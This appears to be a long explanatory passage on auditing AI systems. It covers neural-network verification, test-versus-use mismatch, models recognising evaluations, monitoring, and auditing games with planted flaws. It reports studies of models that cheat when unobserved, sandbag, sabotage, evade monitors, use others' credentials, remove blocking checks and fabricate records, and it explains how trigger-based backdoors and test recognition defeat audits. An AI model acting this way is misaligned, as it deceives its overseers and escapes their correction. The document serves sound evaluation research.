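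Statistical model checking also needs a probability for everything that can happen. If a robot's safety depends on whether a person steps in front of it, the auditor has to assume how often people do. An ordinary model checker can consider both possibilities without assigning them probabilities and prove that the robot is safe in either case. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) cautions that the conclusions of simulation-based methods depend strongly on how representative the sampled conditions are.

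### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

The best evidence of what verification can do comes from an annual competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Each task consists of a trained network, a set of inputs and a requirement on the outputs. Within a time limit, a tool must prove that the requirement holds for every input in the set or find an input that violates it. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The table shows its results on five groups of tasks.

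| Network | Parameters | Requirement | Time limit per task | Tasks settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Filter for sentences | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its class | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Small changes to one or more pixels don't change the label | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
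| Image classifiers trained to be easy to verify | not stated | Small changes to all pixels don't change the label | 6 minutes on average | 38 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | Small changes to all pixels don't change the label | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

When researchers first verified the aircraft networks, some tasks took days and others never finished. Three tools now complete each of these tasks in under two minutes.

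Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 2,000 times as large as the transformers, yet the tool proved every requirement for it. Some of those requirements allowed only one pixel to change, while the transformers contain operations that are harder to bound tightly. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed the transformer tasks, also left out any task that a basic method could easily prove.

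Most of these proofs cover only one input and small changes to it. A proof that no small change alters the label of one photograph doesn't cover any other photograph, so claims about photographs in general still rest on sampling. For one of the classifiers trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN checked 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The classifier labelled 83.5% of the images correctly, and for 66.0% of the images the tool proved that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 of the brightness range would not alter the correct label. Each proof covers every change within that range to one image, but the 66.0% is an estimate from a sample of images.

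Verifiers can be wrong too. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, 77 more than the winner. The designers of those tasks had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always reported a proof would also have got full marks. ACT's result may still be a real advance, but it gave ten wrong answers on other tasks. Another set of 60 tasks contains counterexamples that the designers made hard to find. α,β-CROWN lost points for one answer on that set, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, lost points for eight.

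Another entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs and optimises from the most promising ones. If all the outputs it finds meet the requirement, it reports that the requirement holds. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", because the search may not cover every output the network can produce. The organisers accepted 204 of these verdicts. Two of SobolBox's answers were wrong, both on networks that generate images, apparently because it missed counterexamples that other tools found. Clean runs from a good search can therefore be right almost every time without proving that the requirement holds.

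An unsound verifier is hard to detect from its answers alone, so the organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Who wrote the tool would then matter less. For example, Vibecheck, which came second and had no wrong answers, was largely written by an AI coding assistant over two months.

Auditors often want to know where a policy fails as well as whether it does. Marzari and colleagues compare methods for mapping all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. For one aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a method based partly on sampling took 0.3 seconds and covered 90.5% of the unsafe inputs, with an error of 0.06%.

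Proofs about language models are much more limited. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports guaranteed bounds for single attention layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Computing the bounds takes about a second per sample for the first layer. They concern which earlier words the layer draws on when its input changes slightly. They don't establish what the model will write.

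### Proofs about whole runs

A proof that a policy never chooses a bad action in a given situation doesn't prove that the policy's runs are safe, because small errors can add up over many steps. Marzari and colleagues give this as the reason verifying policies differs from verifying image classifiers. The competition's proofs about aircraft advice, for example, don't prove that two aircraft following the advice will never collide. Proving that would require a model of how the aircraft move.

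Verifying whole runs is much harder. Over-approximations get worse over time, because each step starts from a set of states that is already too large. Marzari and colleagues report that no standard benchmarks exist for this kind of proof, and *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that some promising approaches haven't been applied at the scale practical robots need.

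To avoid following each run, control engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, a number that behaves like the energy of a rolling ball and falls at every step until the system comes to rest. If a verifier proves that the number falls from every state in a region that the system can't leave, the system must eventually settle down. A proof about one step therefore covers runs of any length. One group of competition tasks applied this method to a neural controller for a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions. Two tools solved all 80 tasks, each averaging less than half a minute per task. Most of the other tools couldn't prove any of them.

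### What the proof is about

The usual objection to formal verification is that a proof concerns a model and a written requirement, while people care about the world. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm, but not about the physical machine that runs it.

To make the proof easier, the designers of the drone task replaced the drone's physics with a small neural network trained to imitate it. The proof therefore applies to this world model, which can be wrong about the real drone. Ladner and colleagues also point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers, so a case very close to the limit can come out differently on different machines.

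In Gross's study of sepsis, the trained policy achieved the highest survival probability possible in the full model, which was built from about 17,000 patient records. Gross then found that the policy relied mainly on the doses a patient had already received, and much less on how the patient's condition was changing. That might not work for patients unlike those in the records, so a doctor would have good reason not to trust the policy even though the survival result is correct.

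Requirements are often harder to write formally than models. It is easy to write a formula for "the label stays the same when no pixel changes by more than 1/255", but nobody has one for whether an answer would help someone build a weapon, or whether a room is properly tidy.

People who favour formal guarantees accept much of this objection. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes building AI systems with an explicit world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a proof relative to both. Advocates of formal guarantees reply that an auditor who tests a policy in a simulator also depends on a model, and may miss failures inside that model as well. Model checking rules out such missed failures without adding to the dependence on the model, although testing in the real world avoids that dependence. A proof also covers every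 input in its set, which matters when someone is looking for failures on purpose. KataGo's low failure rate against ordinary opponents did not protect it from an opponent trained to beat it.

When probabilities are uncertain, a model can also give a range for each one instead of a single value. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) describe support for such models in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*. For the original stair robot, if the chance of dust is anywhere between zero and 0.1%, the chance of a fall is at most 0.1%. But these ranges don't account for events that the model leaves out.

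Given this objection, an auditor can't claim that the real robot will never fall, but can still claim that it won't fall unless a stated assumption is false. The auditor can test the assumptions separately. The proof assumes that the reprogrammed robot always returns to its dock when its sensor is dusty. Suppose the auditor puts dust on the sensor 3,000 times and the robot docks every time. By the rule of three, the real robot fails to dock less than 0.1% of the time when its sensor is dusty. If dust reaches the sensor as rarely as the model assumes, the robot falls on at most 2 × 0.0001 × 0.001 of its outings, or one in 5 million. To reach the same bound by watching ordinary outings, the auditor would need to see 15 million without a fall.

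That saving depends on the model including every way the robot can fall. If the model leaves out a child pushing the robot down the stairs, neither the proof nor the 3,000 trials cover that case.

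## What if the system is used differently from how it was tested?

The rule of three assumes that the auditor draws test cases in the same proportions as they will occur in use. If a robot passes 1,000 trials in tidy rooms, its failure rate in tidy rooms is probably below 0.3%, but it could still fail half the time in cluttered ones. Testing a wider range of cases can correct this, but it doesn't help if the system can still distinguish tests from ordinary use and behaves differently during them.

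### Conditions that are rare in tests but common in use

Srivastava models the mismatch with a single hidden condition that triggers a fault. The condition holds in a fraction ε of test cases and in a larger fraction δ of cases in use. One of his examples is a self-driving car tested on journeys with almost no snow, whose owner drives only in a snowy region.

Suppose a system fails exactly when a certain condition holds, and the condition holds in one test case in 100,000 but in one case in ten in actual use. An auditor who runs 10,000 random tests has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and would then conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03%. The rate in use is 10%, more than 300 times that bound. To have a 95% chance of finding a failure, the auditor would need about 300,000 tests from the original mix, but only 29 cases drawn from actual use.

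Srivastava proves that no way of analysing the test results can avoid this problem. Let L be the difference in average loss between cases with and without the condition, where losses run from 0 to 1. However the auditor estimates the risk in use from m random tests, there is a system for which the average error is at least

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m.

In the example L is 1, so the error is at least 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023. The proof compares two systems:

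1. One system is safe. The other behaves identically except when the condition holds, so their risks in use differ by at least δL.
2. All m tests miss the condition with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^m. The auditor then gets the same results from both systems and has to give them the same estimate.
3. That estimate can't be right for both. Its two errors add up to at least δL, so their average is at least δL/2.

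These steps give a bound of (δL/2) × (1 − ε)^m, or 0.045 in the example. Srivastava's bound is half as large because his proof first turns the estimate into a yes-or-no verdict, which loses some information. Both are worst-case bounds, and he doesn't claim that typical trained systems contain such a condition.

An auditor who knows how the two mixes differ can correct for it. With importance weighting, n clean tests give a bound of 3M/n on the failure rate in use, where M is the largest ratio of a case's probability in use to its probability in testing. Here M and n are both 10,000, so the bound is a useless 300%. But if no group of cases is more than one percentage point more common in use than in testing, the failure rate in use can exceed the rate in testing by at most one point. A thousand clean tests would then put the failure rate in use below 1.3% instead of 0.3%. The auditor needs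 data about actual use to know how large the mismatch is.

### Choosing the tests

An auditor who thinks of snow can simply test the car in snow. Srivastava therefore also considers auditors who choose every test freely and learn from earlier results. In his construction, a scrambling function marks a fraction ε of all possible inputs as triggers, and nothing else about an input reveals whether it is marked. Each test hits a trigger with probability ε however the auditor chooses it, which leads to a lower bound of

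(εL / 4) × (1 − mε).

With the same numbers, this is about 0.000002, or one ten-thousandth of the bound for random tests. It is small because triggers scattered at random are as rare in use as in testing. The result proves that some faults escape every search, but these faults would do little harm.

A fault can be both impossible to find and common in use only if someone supplies the triggers. Srivastava constructs such a case from a trapdoor function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. The system misbehaves only when a message arrives with its matching code, and only the holder of the key can work out the code for a given message. The holder could attach a code to every message in use, while an auditor would have almost no chance of guessing one. The proof assumes that the auditor can't run the function, because an auditor who could run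 it could pick a code and calculate the matching message. The case describes a deliberate back door and has little bearing on accidental gaps in testing, such as a car that was never tested in snow.

Access to the system's internals could help. Srivastava considers a *probe*, a program that reads the system's internal activity and reports whether the condition holds. Suppose a probe detects the condition 90% of the time and raises a false alarm in 5% of other cases. If it flags 13.5% of the cases in use, the condition holds in

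(0.135 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 10%

of them. However rare the condition was in testing, the auditor can now see how common it is in use.

His theorem about probes requires cases from actual use, though, and an auditor who has those may not need a probe. Estimating the risk to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 55,000 cases with this probe under the theorem. It takes 738 under Hoeffding's formula if the auditor can judge directly whether each case was a failure. The probe is more useful when nobody can judge the outputs reliably, but somebody still has to know which condition it should detect.

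### Systems that can tell they are being tested

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studies systems whose behaviour depends on a signal that differs between tests and use. The signal might be a sentence announcing the test, or just a standard way of formatting questions. A system can meet this definition without any intention to deceive, for example if it has accidentally learned to rely on a feature found mainly in tests.

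His theorem has three assumptions:

- The auditor observes the system's behaviour in a finite set of situations.
- The system's behaviour can depend on the signal.
- Two possible systems behave identically in all the tested situations but differently elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no test confined to those situations can determine which of the two systems the auditor has. Both systems take each action with the same probability throughout the test, so any given record of the test is as likely with one system as with the other, and so is any verdict based on that record.

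The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, that there is a signal. Without one, the same argument would apply to Dijkstra's multiplier, since a faulty multiplier may agree with a correct one on every product anyone has tried. Testing more multiplications would at least cover more of the possible products, but if the signal is present in every test, even a million more tests would not show how the system behaves without it.

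Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent is always careful to avoid the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 9 times and the other failed 8 times. In 100,000 runs under the conditions of use, the careful agent failed 24 times and the other failed 48,381 times.

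He also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to give one harmless label when its instructions announced a test and another when they announced real use. After training on about 1,500 examples, the model chose correctly every time on new questions, as long as the announcement kept its original wording. When he reworded the announcements, it gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two thirds of them. The experiment shows that ordinary training methods can produce this kind of switch, but it isn't evidence that models develop one on their own.

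Santos-Grueiro concludes that passing a behavioural test supports a claim about how the system behaves under the test's conditions, and that extending this claim to other conditions requires further evidence. He doesn't claim that behavioural tests are useless, or that a system that passes them is probably deceptive.

### How well language models recognise tests

Several groups have measured whether language models can tell tests from real use. A 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues contains 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that the best score across nine leading models was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for *agentic* transcripts, where a model uses tools to carry out a task. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5.

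A model may be able to recognise tests without using that ability. *EvalDetectBench* separates the ability from a model's tendency to consider whether it is in a test and act on the answer. This tendency is harder to measure. Researchers often count how many transcripts mention a test in the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This gives only a lower bound, because a model may distinguish tests without writing about them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models studied.

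Developers publish some of these measurements in *system cards*, the reports on testing and risk released with new models. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the rates of test recognition "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic later had an investigator with access to the model's internals review transcripts from its automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the review linked recognition to a specific choice by the model in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition to nearly the level of American models within months.

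### Recognition can bias a test either way

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Their training cut the rate of covert rule-breaking in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often mentioned being tested, and their experiments showed that recognising a test made covert rule-breaking less likely. They couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

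In a more recent experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that offered a chance to cheat, with and without an opening sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The sentence reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice tested only one task and calls the work very tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did. The effect evidently varies between models, so an auditor can't assume its size.

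A system can also behave worse in a test than in use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six models respected warnings that blocked their way. They compared a test with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

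The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but their view of the test's purpose seemed to matter more. They respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts where their reasoning identified the right purpose, but in only 22.8% where it identified the purpose as resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. In those attempts, they presumably treated the warning as one of the malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately.

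If a model ignores a warning in such a test, the claim that it always respects warnings is false, even if its reasoning mentioned being tested. But the auditor can't treat the test's failure rate as the rate in use. Hsu and Arnesen's figures weaken the separate claim that the model would have behaved properly in real work, because the models' reasoning also mentioned being tested in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. A model that misbehaves when it thinks it is being tested may therefore misbehave in real work too.

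### What developers conclude from clean results

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a clear example of a clean run. OpenAI gave the model very difficult hacking problems and planted an easier route to the answer in a system the model had no permission to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra did so in none.

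OpenAI warns that this zero doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, because the test covered only two planted services in an unusual kind of task. It also suggests treating a test in which a model reasons about how it will be graded much like one whose questions were in the training data. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI clarified that readers should weigh the absence of failures against the remaining failures, the evidence of test recognition and the limits of monitoring.

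A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that Astra probably recognised the test, because it reasoned about grading in at least half of the runs. OpenAI says most of this reasoning was about whether the problem was deliberately impossible, not whether someone had planted the forbidden system. If so, Astra's recognising the test may explain less of the clean result than the critic suggests.

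The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Astra and Sol, using simulated difficult hacking tasks in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra without OpenAI's cyber filters attacked software outside its task in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3%. This test and OpenAI's ranked the models in opposite orders, although both examined whether a model attacks things without permission. An auditor who had run only OpenAI's test would have had a clean result for Astra, the model that failed more often in the Institute's test.

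Newer models make clean results harder to interpret. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi writes that OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising them. thezvi argues that equal scores under those conditions indicate a decline in alignment. cheema complains that Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.2 recognised tests but gave almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers therefore can't work out how far to adjust the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

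### Making tests harder to recognise

Developers can recover some of the lost evidence in several ways, such as making tests more realistic. Santos-Grueiro proves that a system's behaviour can differ between tests and use only as much as the information available to it differs. For example, if the best possible detector, given an even mix of tests and real cases, could correctly identify only 55% of them, the failure rates in tests and in use could differ by at most ten percentage points.

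OpenAI built tests for Astra from 54,218 past programming tasks by its own staff. For each task, it kept the real conversation up to the last turn and had Astra and another model, Sol, each write a new ending, while a language model imitated the tools. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's endings and 73 of Sol's. Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task where either model's reasoning showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the recognition that shows in its reasoning doesn't explain its advantage.

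Astra might still recognise a simulation without saying so, which could affect the results. When OpenAI asked Sol to pick out the real ending from pairs of real and simulated ones, Sol was wrong 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But Astra is a stronger model and may notice clues that Sol misses. A limit of ten percentage points would also be very loose here, since only 0.063% of Astra's endings received a serious flag. In addition, the monitor relied on the chain of thought to detect misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, so some of the drop in flags could be due to less revealing reasoning.

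### Monitoring real use

Monitoring avoids the mismatch between tests and use, because the cases come from actual use. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's work with tools for outside customers. If the monitor would have caught a failure, a month without one supports an upper bound on the failure rate under that month's conditions. But a failure may do its damage before anyone finds it.

The monitor may also miss failures. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, said the ability to monitor a model's reasoning "has no good substitute now", Transformer reported.

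OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors and gives them a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour. According to Infobae, the agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records without telling the user. Like other adversarial searches, these audits don't measure how common such behaviour is. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that fixed tests, observation of real use and adversarial audits provide better evidence together than any of them does alone.

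### Changing what the model recognises

Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. An auditor using this method could have found behaviour that an ordinary test would have missed. Anthropic has used a similar method on its own models, and Claude Opus 4.7 became more deceptive when researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested.

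Hua and colleagues had trained their model to behave a certain way in use, so they could check that the method worked. An auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know how it will behave in use and can't make that comparison. Suppressing one representation may leave other clues intact, so recognition of the test may still have contributed to a clean result. Bad behaviour after the change is also ambiguous, because altering a model's internal activity can disrupt more than its recognition of tests. An auditor can check for this by making random changes of the same size. If those don't produce the bad behaviour, general disruption is a less likely cause.

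## How can auditors measure what a clean run would have caught?

An auditor can estimate how well an audit detects a given kind of flaw by planting known flaws of that kind in copies of the system, running the whole audit on the copies and calculating the share of planted flaws it finds. Hua and colleagues checked their method the same way.

### Planting faults

Software testers call this *mutation testing*. They make many copies of a program and make one small change to each, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". Each copy is a *mutant*, and the tests *kill* a mutant if at least one test fails on it. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them, and testers try to leave these out of the count.

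Suppose an auditor plants 20 faults and the audit finds 14. The estimated power is 70%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 88%. If the chance of a flaw was 50% before the audit, a clean run lowers it to 23% if the power is 70%, 35% if it is 46%, and 11% if it is 88%. Measuring the power to within five percentage points would take about 320 planted faults. Even if the audit found all 20, its true miss rate for such faults could be as high as 14%.

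For the cleaning robot, the auditor can calculate the power exactly. The next table shows the effect of planting a flaw in a proxy that should reward each room equally. The last column gives the chance that 20 random draws from the 28 pairs of deterministic policies include an inversion.

| Planted flaw | Example | Inversions | Chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores one room | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0% |
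| Ignores two rooms | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 52% |
| Penalises one room | (1, 1, −1) | 6 | 99% |

The average is 50%, but it depends on the mix of planted flaws. An auditor who planted only penalties would report a power of 99%, so it's better to report power separately for each kind of flaw.

Because a learned policy has no readable rules to alter, testers can damage the trained network, for example by removing a neuron, or plant a mistake in the training setup and train a new agent. *muPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) analysed 2,787 posts from GitHub and question-and-answer sites for programmers to find out which mistakes developers make. The mistakes included a badly chosen discount factor and too little training. The researchers derived 15 kinds of mutant from them and built eight into a tool. On four simulated tasks, these mutants distinguished strong sets of tests from weak ones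 better than an earlier tool's mutants did.

A mutant may do badly because of chance in training rather than the planted fault. Thomas and colleagues criticise one early study for judging each mutant on a single repetition. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023), which describes the earlier tool, reports that the definition of a kill also matters. Its experiments included mutants that passed in their training environment but failed in modified versions of it. An audit confined to the training environment would have missed those faults.

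### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one group plants a flaw in a language model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting errors in the reward models that score chatbots, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it.

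A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but researchers can run an automated auditor on the same game as often as they like. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that solved this game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

*AuditBench* extends the game to 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess, which makes 56 models. An automated investigator had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

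| What the investigator could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Chat, and alter its internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, and write the beginnings of its answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and have it write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and have it continue plain text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, another language model generated a wide range of prompts. Without those prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat.

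Access to the model's internals didn't reliably increase detection power. Tools with this access raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools distracted the investigator. Honesty steering, for instance, often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed the false leads.

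The averages also hide large differences between flaws. With chat alone, the investigator detected a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. In one of the models with a planted bias against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in only 1 of 16 attempts. Adding an *activation oracle*, a second model that describes the first one's internal activity in words, raised that to 14 of 16.

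### False alarms

Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted flaw, and wrong guesses are not penalised. The success rates therefore don't measure how often the same investigator would accuse a harmless model. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, questioned a model with no planted behaviour. When a prompt pressed it to name a hidden goal, it apparently made some up. Of its answers, 9% matched a wish to make users emotionally attached and 6.5% matched a habit of self-promotion, both planted in other models.

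*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game about *sandbagging*, where a model hides its abilities during a test. The UK's AI Security Institute ran the game with FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team trained two models to do worse than they could unless the input contained a secret trigger. It added three harmless models, two of which had odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning. A second team had to decide which of the five were sandbagging.

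In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It identified one of the two sandbagging models but declared the other the only model fit for release. It also wrongly accused all three harmless models, one of which was a copy of the team's trusted reference model with added layers that did nothing.

The second phase gave the team 80 more person-hours and let it train the models. When the team trained the sandbagging model it had missed on a single correct answer, the model's performance improved greatly, which revealed the sandbagging. But for the sandbagging model it had already caught, the team lowered its estimated probability of sandbagging from 93% to 49%. An auditor measuring detection power should therefore count final verdicts, since a team can notice a real flaw and later dismiss it.

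Anthropic tested its own release audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless models. An automated agent tested all five, and a human auditor then had two hours to judge them.

| Audit | Flawed models found | Harmless models accused |
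|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging game, without training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Sandbagging game, with training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Anthropic's audit, with the human auditor | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

The automated agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but it lost that evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into one report. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

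These samples are tiny. At 95% confidence, finding all three flawed models is compatible with a power as low as 37%, and accusing neither of the two harmless ones is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, counting those in a practice game, and one team of auditors can't support quantitative guarantees.

Simulating a flaw takes much less compute than retraining a model to have one, so an auditor can run thousands of simulations. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) does this for an audit that looks for groups of questions on which a language model makes unusually many errors. To measure false alarms, the researchers shuffled the errors among the questions 50,000 times, so that any pattern the audit found was false. On one set of questions, the audit still confirmed a pattern in 3.7% to 8.4% of shuffles, depending on its settings. To measure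 power, they simulated a group with an error rate above the 40% rate elsewhere. The group's error rate had to be at least 76% for the audit to find it about 80% of the time. A clean result from this audit is therefore weak evidence that no group has an error rate of, say, 50%.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model a little further on a narrow set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the internal activity of such models before and after the extra training, on the first few words of unrelated texts. In a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference pointed to words such as "culinary". An automated investigator with this information was over 30 times better at identifying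 specific details of the training than one that could only chat with the model. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace.

That remedy didn't work consistently in *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). (A *model organism* is a model with a planted flaw.) The researchers used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, including a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each behaviour appeared about equally often under every method. Mixing in unrelated data made the behaviour harder for an activation oracle to find in two of eight comparisons and easier in two. It made little difference in the other four.

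Imitation had a larger effect. When a fresh model learned the behaviour by copying the answers of a model that already had it, the oracle's average success rate was 16.3%, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues recommend planting each flaw by several methods, including imitation, and checking that the versions show the flaw equally often. All their models had only about a billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to larger ones.

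Planting a flaw can also damage a model in ways that make the flaw harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined models that use a hidden rule to decide whether to buy a car. Their original training had taught them to answer only "yes" or "no", and one of them gave no reason when asked to explain its decision. In another collection of 19 models, a tool that translates internal activity into likely words worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge. The researchers recommend checking that a planted-flaw model has kept the original's general knowledge, conversational ability and reasoning. If it hasn't, developers can average its weights with the original's, which repairs some of the damage but also weakens the planted behaviour.

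These precautions make planted flaws more realistic, but the measurement still doesn't cover flaws that nobody thought to plant. It also doesn't cover a model that recognises the audit and behaves well until the audit ends, since Prasanna and colleagues report that no existing model organism reliably evades audits strategically.

### Estimating what remains unseen

Without planting any faults, an auditor can estimate how much an audit has not yet covered. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

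Suppose an auditor runs a robot 1,000 times in randomly chosen rooms and sorts the runs by what the robot did. There are 60 kinds of behaviour, and 12 of them occurred only once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next run will show a new kind is

kinds seen exactly once / number of runs = 12/1,000 = 1.2%.

This works because the order of a random sample is arbitrary, so any run could have come last. If a run had come last, it would have shown a new kind of behaviour only if no other run showed the same kind, which is true of 12 runs in 1,000. The next run should therefore show a new kind about as often.

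If all 60 kinds are harmless, a failure on the next run would have to be something new, so the Good-Turing estimate also limits the chance of a failure. The rule of three gives a tighter limit from the same clean run, 0.3%, but it relies on the oracle to recognise every failure. A high Good-Turing estimate is a reason to doubt that the oracle can. If 300 kinds of behaviour had occurred only once, the rule of three would still give 0.3%, yet about 30% of future runs would show behaviour the auditor had never seen, which an oracle designed for familiar behaviour might misjudge.

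Marcel Böhme applied the estimate to fuzzing in *STADS* (2018), counting an input as a new discovery if it takes a new path through the program. In one example, the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 in a million after 12 hours and 0.8 in a million after a day. A tester can stop when the estimate falls below an agreed threshold.

The estimate depends on how finely the auditor sorts the runs. If every run counts as its own kind, the estimate is 100%. If the only kinds are "pass" and "fail", the estimate is zero whenever there are two or more runs and all of them pass.

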